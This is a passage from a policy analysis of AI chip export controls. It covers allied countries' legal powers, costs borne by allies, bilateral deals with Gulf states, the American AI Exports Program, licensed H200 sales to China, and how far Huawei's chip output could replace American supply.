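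This is only weak evidence against a negotiated group. Washington drew up the list alone, and the favoured allies accepted no obligation to refuse anyone's orders. The rule also did not last long enough to show whether quotas would have kept chips away from prohibited users. But the protests show that a published ranking offends countries that Washington also wants as customers, and a closed group would have the same problem if membership brought easier access to chips.

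### What allied law allows

A member can only promise controls that its own law permits. CSIS compared the relevant powers in a survey dated March 2025.

| Power | United States | EU member states | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| License advanced chips and equipment outside the multilateral lists | Yes | Yes, state by state | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Yes, but more narrowly |
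| Restrict otherwise uncontrolled goods by end use | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, possibly more | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Restrict citizens' services under export control law | Yes, including help for advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only |
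| Control foreign-made products of national technology | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent |

All these allies could therefore require licences for AI chips without waiting for Wassenaar. The Dutch and Japanese governments both imposed controls beyond Wassenaar's in 2023. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which permits national controls for public security, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to cover 23 types of chipmaking equipment. These controls contradict the claim in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 critique of the MATCH Act, that neither government can go beyond Wassenaar.

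The missing powers matter more when a company tries to avoid licensing. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for chemicals sold to South Korea's chip industry, and some Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which Japanese law did not cover. A member of the new group could likewise refuse a licence to export a server but be unable to stop its company from supplying the same server from a factory abroad. Taiwan may soon gain the power to prevent this. Its trade agreement with the United States obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations, according to Just Security.

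The EU conducts trade policy, but member states decide on export licences, so the Commission could not promise the United States that all 27 would control AI chips. A group that included only the Netherlands and Germany would leave out the other 25. Goods also move freely within the single market, so a company could ship most unlisted items to another member state and export them from there, unless that state applied the same control. The Dutch government has pressed for a common European approach, partly so that China cannot single out the Netherlands for retaliation.

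Objections to the MATCH Act are about sovereignty as well as law. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government wanted to make sure the bill did not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The bill's supporters reply that if allies wrote the controls into their own law, Washington would not need to apply the foreign direct product rule to them. Companies would also avoid a conflict with Chinese regulations of April 2026, which let Beijing forbid companies in China to comply with foreign rules like this one.

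### Who bears the cost

The same rules can cost some allies much more than others. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven losses its controls cause in allied economies if it wants allies to keep cooperating. In 2023, Japanese officials and executives worried about Chinese retaliation and about companies that depended on Chinese customers. Park adds that disputes in Washington over whether Nvidia should keep selling to China make allies' sacrifices harder to justify.

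ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉's (2026) Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The losses would also fall on American companies. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, as Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports. American companies that already face tighter rules would gain if their Dutch and Japanese competitors had to follow the same ones.

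Retaliation can also hit industries unrelated to the restricted goods. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes how an American rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Nexperia's parent, Wingtech, was on the list. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia under emergency powers, and China blocked exports of the company's chips. More than 70 per cent of those chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of factory closures.

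Washington and Beijing then agreed to a truce that, among other things, delayed the American ownership rule by a year. China eased its export ban, and the Dutch government later reversed its takeover. Dutch officials had known the rule was coming, but Tan argues that Washington used the warning to press for the removal of Nexperia's chief executive and did not plan a joint response. European carmakers suffered most of the damage from a danger that an American rule had created.

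Compensation could take several forms. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) suggests that better access to allied markets would gradually make up for South Korea's lost exports to China. Trade concessions are easy to write into an agreement, but they might not reach the companies that lose sales. For example, a lower American tariff on Dutch goods would help many exporters, but most of the loss fell on ASML and its suppliers. Joint investment, which Tan recommends for moving chip assembly out of China, would better address the weakness that Nexperia exposed. Tan also proposes a mutual guarantee that all members would restrict strategic exports to China if it retaliated against one of them. This guarantee would deter Beijing only if it believed that countries that sell a lot to China would join in.

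The MATCH Act does little of this. The House text requires agencies to assess what incentives allies might need but provides no money for them. The original bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies headquartered elsewhere, which would help South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. ASML has no comparable exemption.

### Speed and breadth

Binding rules would make refusals easier to sustain. A licensing official under pressure from a national manufacturer could point to a legal duty, and a new government could not quietly abandon it. A treaty would also restrain the United States, and allies have reason to want that. Tan notes that the Netherlands gave up sales of its most advanced lithography machines to China, and that the United States then approved sales to China of the H200, a chip that depends on those machines. A reciprocal agreement could have given the Dutch government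 a right to be consulted, or even to object.

A binding regime would be slow to create, and its rules would be slow to revise. Wolf and Weinstein, who argued for a new regime of core allies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, expected that creating one might take many years. Washington has since lost some of the people who would negotiate it. According to CSIS, long-serving negotiators have left and BIS has curtailed its staff's contacts with foreign governments. Once in force, the rules would need frequent revision. The United States has rewritten its own chip controls repeatedly since 2022, and six legislatures could hardly match that pace. Members could put the duties in the treaty and leave thresholds to a technical committee, but if that committee worked by consensus, a single member could still hold up a revision.

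The group's narrow membership and scope are harder to fix. Six members might be enough for chipmaking equipment, because so few countries produce it. But AI servers pass through many more countries on their way to a data centre, and any state with an export credit agency can help finance them. Neither bill covers export credit, so a member could meet every licensing duty and still compete for approved sales by offering cheaper loans. Countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which host data centres but make no key equipment, would not be members, yet the group would depend on them to report where the chips went.

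Wolf and Weinstein recommend that allies first agree on the legal powers and resources that every export control agency should have, and that each ally then change its own law to match. This step doesn't require a closed group, because a government outside the six could adopt the same standard.

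## The case for national discretion and bilateral deals

Any common standard, even one that every exporter could adopt, would limit what the United States can demand in return for letting a country buy its chips. Defenders of national discretion want to leave Washington free to judge each sale separately and bargain with each buyer. The Trump administration mostly works this way already, so they can cite its record.

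### What Washington gains by deciding alone

One government can change course far faster than a consensus body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. In January 2026 BIS reversed its policy on some chip sales to China with a rule that took effect on publication. In November its rule on remote access took effect three days after BIS announced it. Buyers had far less time to stockpile than they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023.

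Washington can also fit the terms to each buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to balance control over powerful AI systems against promoting American exports (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it set broadly the same terms for most of the world. A Gulf state planning several gigawatts of data centres got the same basic quota as a country that wanted one server hall.

Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that importing governments often choose poor AI projects when left to themselves. Some want to train frontier models on 100,000 H100s, and others want to run their own AI domestically despite record electricity prices. He wants Washington to propose better projects, in which American firms build and run a data centre for American AI systems. If a rule only requires buyers to meet fixed conditions, the choice of project remains with the buyer.

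A government that must approve every buyer meeting published terms also can't demand anything extra in return for approval. Suppose the Malaysian company with the 50-megawatt data centre expects to earn $300 million more (an invented figure) with American chips than with the best alternative. Washington could attach conditions costing almost $300 million, such as inspections or investment in American factories, and the company would still buy. If a common rule required only checks costing $20 million, the company would keep the other $280 million.

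But that sum depends on the buyer's alternatives, so discretion is most valuable to a country with no close competitor. If another exporter's chips are good enough to cut the American advantage to $50 million, Washington can demand no more than that, and the two exporters may drop security conditions to win the order.

### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 the United States reached AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that these deals were necessary because Washington already required licences to export advanced chips to both countries. This requirement gave American negotiators something to trade.

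According to the White House, the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Common minimum terms could include the promise on security regulations but could hardly include the one on data centres.

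In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and the state-owned Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Counted as B300s, 35,000 chips have about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the basic three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for a whole second-tier country. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes a much larger plan for a joint campus in Abu Dhabi, with a capacity of five gigawatts and a cost of more than $30 billion.

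*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argues that much depended on whether Trump had used American leverage to reduce the risks. Outsiders can judge this only in part, because American law normally keeps licence information confidential. Confidentiality may help a government accept inspections that it would refuse in public, but it also prevents other exporters from seeing whether Washington has relaxed its terms to win a sale. In the game between two exporters, undercutting was more attractive when it took longer to discover. The Emirates has since made at least one public commitment, when it and eight other American partners pledged in November 2026 to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National.

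### How the exports programme works

Executive Order 14320, of 23 July 2025, appears to extend the Gulf approach to other countries. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, now the American SI Exports Program. The department launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine everything from chips to finished applications. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei already sell similar "AI in a box" packages aimed at customers with little technical expertise, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025).

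The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A group of companies forms a consortium and chooses an "anchor member", which must have its principal place of business in the United States and no foreign parent.
2. The group assembles a package with five layers: hardware and related infrastructure, including cloud services; data pipelines and labelling systems; AI models; security for those models; and applications for a field such as health care or finance.
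3. It names at least one target country or region and lists the federal support it wants. It doesn't need a buyer.
4. The Commerce Department checks within 14 business days that the application is complete.
5. The department consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, then decides whether the package serves the national interest. It aims to do so within 60 days and uses no fixed scoring formula.

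Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if manufacturing in the United States accounts for at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. Dies fabricated in Taiwan do not seem to count towards that share, but the department may approve a package that falls short. Companies controlled from China or another "country of concern" cannot be members or subcontractors. A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier, or provide the AI models, only in exceptional cases and only for its home market. For example, a French developer might supply the models for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Morocco.

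The application window ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department designated the first 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the list has 19 anchor members, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports. A second route opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal needs.

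Designation puts a package on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats offer to foreign buyers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). It can also bring priority in licence reviews, referrals to federal lenders and diplomatic support. It does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and each lender still applies its own credit standards.

A consortium doesn't have to name a buyer, so Commerce can designate a package before anyone knows who will use the chips. The customer check has to wait for the licence application. The security terms start with the seller's own description of its measures and the American or comparable standards they meet.

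Priority in licensing helps little in countries where companies can export without a licence, so IAPS expected the programme to appeal most to consortia selling where licences are required. The November 2026 rule extended licence requirements to more countries, which should have made designation more useful.

The programme has been slow. On the published timetable, a complete application filed on 30 June would have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce announced the first designations eight weeks later, almost sixteen months after the executive order. In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) called the rollout delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". A government acting alone can reverse a licensing policy in a day, but building a programme that works with dozens of companies takes longer.

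### Deals that would have happened anyway

Before the first application deadline, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might mostly be credited with sales that American firms would have made without it. They judge the programme by its additionality, meaning whether federal support changes what happens. The first project that officials marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already established.

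They trace the problem to the call for proposals, which names no priority countries and explains its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. Companies have to work out for themselves which sales would serve the national interest, and they have an obvious reason to favour the ones they already wanted. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, raises the same doubt, since the companies' existing distribution channels seem to work well enough.

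The administration answers by pointing to poorer markets. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that governments in the Global South struggle to sort through the American industry's many separate products, while Chinese companies sell packages that are easy to understand. IAPS also suggests that American companies may neglect countries where revenue is low but Washington wants influence. Both arguments are much stronger for supporting a sale to El Salvador than one to South Korea. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept the aim but warn that deals that need state support are also the most likely to produce expensive projects that are little used.

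Under their proposals, Washington would keep control of the decisions. Commerce would publish a list of priority markets and ask each applicant what obstacle is blocking its deal. Support would depend on customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. Those conditions overlap heavily with the licensing half of common minimum terms, but one government would set them for its own programme.

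### Chips for China

Sales to China are the hardest test of discretion, because the controls were chiefly meant to restrain China. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits include the H200 but exclude the B200.

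An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including customer screening. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the volume cap as 50 per cent of American volume for each product. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China. The cap therefore rises and falls with American demand, regardless of how Chinese buyers intend to use the chips.

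The laboratory test also gives Washington a way to collect its money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing, and a proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips as they pass through. The more favourable review applies only to this route. Reexports of the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's client note *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

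On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, made the first results public by releasing licence records that the government normally keeps confidential (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records show approvals for 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If each chip had the H200's TPP score, the approved chips would total about 13.9 billion TPP, nearly 18 times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic three-year quota for a second-tier country.

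EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables are dated 11 May and list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and that Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

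The government has therefore collected little of the duty it might have expected. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the approved sales would have yielded about $6.6 billion.

The quality of the review is harder to judge. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The dates weaken this criticism somewhat. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined it only in June 2026, after the approvals, according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState. Tencent, the only buyer on the list when BIS approved the sales, accounted for about 17 per cent of the approved chips. The committee also said that every application had rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the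 rating could not help officials tell one buyer from another.

### Data centres abroad

On 20 November, four days after Commerce designated the 33 consortia, Trump said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China "will take all of them" and said he wanted companies to build in the United States (AP, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He singled out a planned data centre in Finland and said he had not yet told his own officials about the policy (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not explain how the tax would work. *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) notes that only Congress can impose taxes.

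Federal lenders were considering support for data centres in El Salvador and Turkey. One of the 33 designated consortia, led by Dell and using Nvidia technology, exists to sell to El Salvador. Revista E&N's *El Salvador* describes a package that would keep the country's data, models and processing within its borders, but found no purchase contract as of 19 November.

EXIM and the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in developing countries, have discussed financing the Salvadoran project, but neither has committed money. The Salvadoran state would own the data centre and hopes to start construction in the first half of 2027, according to Revista E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*.

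These policies could be compatible. Washington might tax American companies that build their own data centres abroad while lending to foreign owners that buy American equipment. But Trump did not make that distinction in his remarks, and by 6 December the administration was moving to reverse the pledge, according to *Trump administration begins backtracking on no data centers abroad pledge* (Knox, 2026).

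Sudden changes like this weaken Washington's bargaining position even if it later withdraws them. If the Malaysian company sees a 30 per cent chance that a new American policy will wipe out its $300 million advantage, that advantage is worth only $210 million to it, and it will accept fewer conditions. The same problem had already affected the exports programme in June, when the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 model. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the order undermined the government's own strategy of spreading American AI.

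### Discipline for partners

The H200 sales have also led to a charge of hypocrisy, because Washington asks its partners to coordinate export controls and investment screening while it sells advanced chips to China for a fee. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, described this as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The January rule supports the charge, since a Chinese company is more likely to get a licence if its H200s pass through the United States, where the government collects the duty, than if they come from another country.

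The administration replies that the sales serve American interests and that the conditions protect security. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security", and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The administration has also pointed to the benefit for American taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. After the committee published the records, Commerce stressed that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

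This is a reasonable defence of selling an older chip under conditions, but it doesn't justify giving allies less freedom. A Dutch minister could defend servicing older lithography machines in China in almost the same words.

Some buyers seem willing to tolerate this. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that American unpredictability was a risk for the Gulf but also an opportunity, because companies want more stable places to put their data. Eric Leandri, head of the Abu Dhabi AI company Aleria, said his firm remained committed to Nvidia and the Gulf did not need to build a complete technology industry of its own. Countries that have less money and matter less to Washington may be less patient.

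## The case against exclusive controls, and how far Chinese supply can replace American chips

A government that loses patience with Washington can try to buy from China. Countries that host data centres, American chip makers and the Chinese government object to exclusive controls for different reasons, but this alternative strengthens all their objections. If buyers can get comparable chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, they have little reason to accept inspections and tenant checks. Common minimum terms would then cover a shrinking share of sales.

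### What buyer states want

The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The Singaporean and Malaysian governments reacted more mildly than one would expect from this argument. In a joint statement on 17 November, two Singaporean ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with American officials and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

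Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore accounts for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue on paper, but only 1 per cent of the chips operate there. Wong thought the country could manage a fall in sales recorded in Singapore for chips used elsewhere, and worried more about supplies for its own data centres. The same day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

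Singapore also wants more help from the American side. Its police have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Teo said the authorities had received very little information from Supermicro, an American server maker they believe took part in the transactions, and that they had told their American counterparts about this (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

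Malaysia has more at stake. Chinese customers account for about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In the worst case modelled by the Malaysian bank CIMB, the rule would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs*). Even so, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

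On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so it has no record of its own to check. Some Malaysian politicians are warier of cooperation, and one MP asked whether the country's trade agreement with the United States might oblige it to join sanctions on China, its largest trading partner (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*).

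Neither government objects to checks as such. Both were still asking what the rule meant after Washington announced it, and both wanted information that American agencies or companies hold. Publishing common terms and requiring the parties to share information would address much of this complaint. But Malaysia has also left room for alternatives, with Johari reassuring operators that the restrictions covered only the most advanced American chips and that "other chips are fine".

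### Sales that pay for a rival

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that American policy forced his company to cede a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap*. The argument is that chip makers use revenue from current chips to develop the next ones, so every sale Nvidia loses helps a competitor improve. Developers who adapt their models to Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, and each fix makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. The research group Epoch AI thinks this feedback loop could work for Huawei, though it is only beginning.

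Huawei is selling more AI chips in China. It shipped 572,000 there in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent to 678,000. These figures come from the market research firm IDC, which did not say which Nvidia products it counted. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model so that the two Chinese companies could tune it for Huawei's chips.

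American controls explain only part of this. Beijing promotes domestic chips and makes Chinese companies seek approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, so lifting the American controls would not return the whole $50 billion to Nvidia. Huawei is currently limited more by shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity, which it can't easily buy, than by a lack of money.

### China's position

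The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and calls for developing countries to have a greater voice in AI governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

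The objection is to a fixed group of American allies. Beijing would find it harder to call common minimum terms exclusive if any exporter could adopt them, but it could still object if customer checks singled out companies with Chinese parents.

China's conduct is less open than its stated principles. It blocked exports of Nexperia's car chips in 2025, and it wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, called complete self-sufficiency in chips the way forward for the government, the industry and his company. Xu added that China could not accept a future in which others decide whether to sell it chips. Singapore and Malaysia might object to depending on Washington for much the same reason, but they have no prospect of making their own chips.

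### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured by TPP, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is only 6 per cent.

By May, Washington had approved the sale of almost exactly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. If each matched the H200, American licences would have authorised about as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year. A year's output from Huawei would fill only about 15 data centres like the hypothetical 50-megawatt site in Malaysia.

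Memory is the tightest limit. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the ban took effect, but Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Half of the year's chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower and more plentiful memory. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, the version best suited to training, and Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories supply the memory for 240,000 of them.

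Even that may overstate Chinese supply. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the most advanced stacks from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. XMC, the smaller of the two Chinese suppliers in Epoch AI's model, has yet to confirm any production.

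Fabrication is the other constraint. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also produces more faulty dies, and large dies are the most likely to be faulty. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without defects is e⁻ᴬᴰ. At a hypothetical rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14 per cent of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, against 30 per cent of dies measuring 400. This probably explains why Huawei reduced the size of its logic dies by a similar amount between the 910C and the 950.

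Forecasts for later years differ sharply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much memory would raise the share to about 11 per cent. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

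The investment research firm Bernstein, by contrast, expects Chinese suppliers to meet 39 per cent of China's demand in 2026 and more than 100 per cent in 2028, according to 莊, in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*. That surplus would free chips for export. The forecast does not directly contradict Epoch AI's, because Bernstein compares all Chinese suppliers with Chinese demand, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. But Bernstein's forecast depends on demand growing slowly. It expects Chinese chip sales to rise 74 per cent a year, which would multiply them by about 3 (1.74²) in two years and take them from 39 to 118 per cent of 2026 demand. If demand rose by more than 18 per cent by 2028, China would still run short, and IDC expects shipments in China to grow 19 per cent in 2026 alone.

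The gap between individual chips is also widening. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as the four-year-old H100 and about a seventh as much as the B300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier comparison from the Council on Foreign Relations, projected almost the same gap. Huawei compensates by linking more chips, up to 8,192 in the system it plans to ship this quarter. Distant chips in a system that size share congested connections, so performance depends heavily on the workload and the software.

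### What Huawei has sold abroad

Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign buyers. In September Xu said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries with especially strong demand, which Xu did not name.

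The best-documented offer is small. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, that Huawei had bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips and that the State Department was assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei's bid included 1,408 chips to train models and 600 to run them. According to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), the sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and South-East Asia. It does not appear to have been completed so far.

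If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, with a TPP of about 8,000 each, the order would total 16 million TPP, about the same as 1,000 H100s. Washington authorised more than a hundred times as much for G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The draft American rule of March 2026 would have applied only its lightest checks to installations up to about this size.

Malaysia could become a larger customer. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reported in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a project worth about $494 million, meant to give the country more control over its data. If it does choose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to pick Chinese AI chips over American ones. Washington had warned in 2025 that using the 910C could violate American export rules, so a buyer that switches gets a weaker chip and takes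 on legal risk.

Huawei can also sell foreign customers access to chips that stay in China. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud service opened clusters of Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers on 30 November. Huawei and several partners have also built a cluster in southern China for foreign customers, for one billion yuan, or about $150 million (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 a chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips. The precedent matters more than the amount, because export terms that apply only to shipments would not cover sales of access.

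### Training a model and running one

How well a Chinese chip can replace an American one depends on whether the buyer uses it to train models or to run them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks and constantly exchange results, so weak software or an unreliable connection can waste much of their computing power. Running a finished model is less demanding because each request needs fewer chips and a fault affects fewer users. The chips repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

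To illustrate the difference, the table shows how many 950DTs, again at $20,000 each, would on paper match the 25,000 B200s in the hypothetical Malaysian data centre.

| What the buyer needs to match | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: 900 million TPP | 25,000 chips, $1 billion | 112,500 chips, $2.25 billion |
| Memory bandwidth: 200,000 terabytes a second | 25,000 chips, $1 billion | 50,000 chips, $1 billion |

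For work limited by arithmetic, as most training is, the Chinese system costs more than twice as much as Nvidia's and would take 35 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output of the 950DT. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the hardware costs the same. Nvidia's advantage would probably be larger in practice than the table shows, because its software keeps chips busier and Huawei's larger clusters use more electricity.

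### Chinese laboratories as a test

Excluded buyers do not simply switch to Chinese chips. Washington has restricted Chinese laboratories' access to American chips since 2022, and Huawei serves those laboratories before anyone else, yet they have switched much further for running models than for training them.

DeepSeek tuned V4 to run on Huawei's chips, and its own service runs on them. But when it tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, although they can train on domestic ones at extra cost. Smugglers reportedly sell servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in China for about $1 million each, far above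 the usual price.

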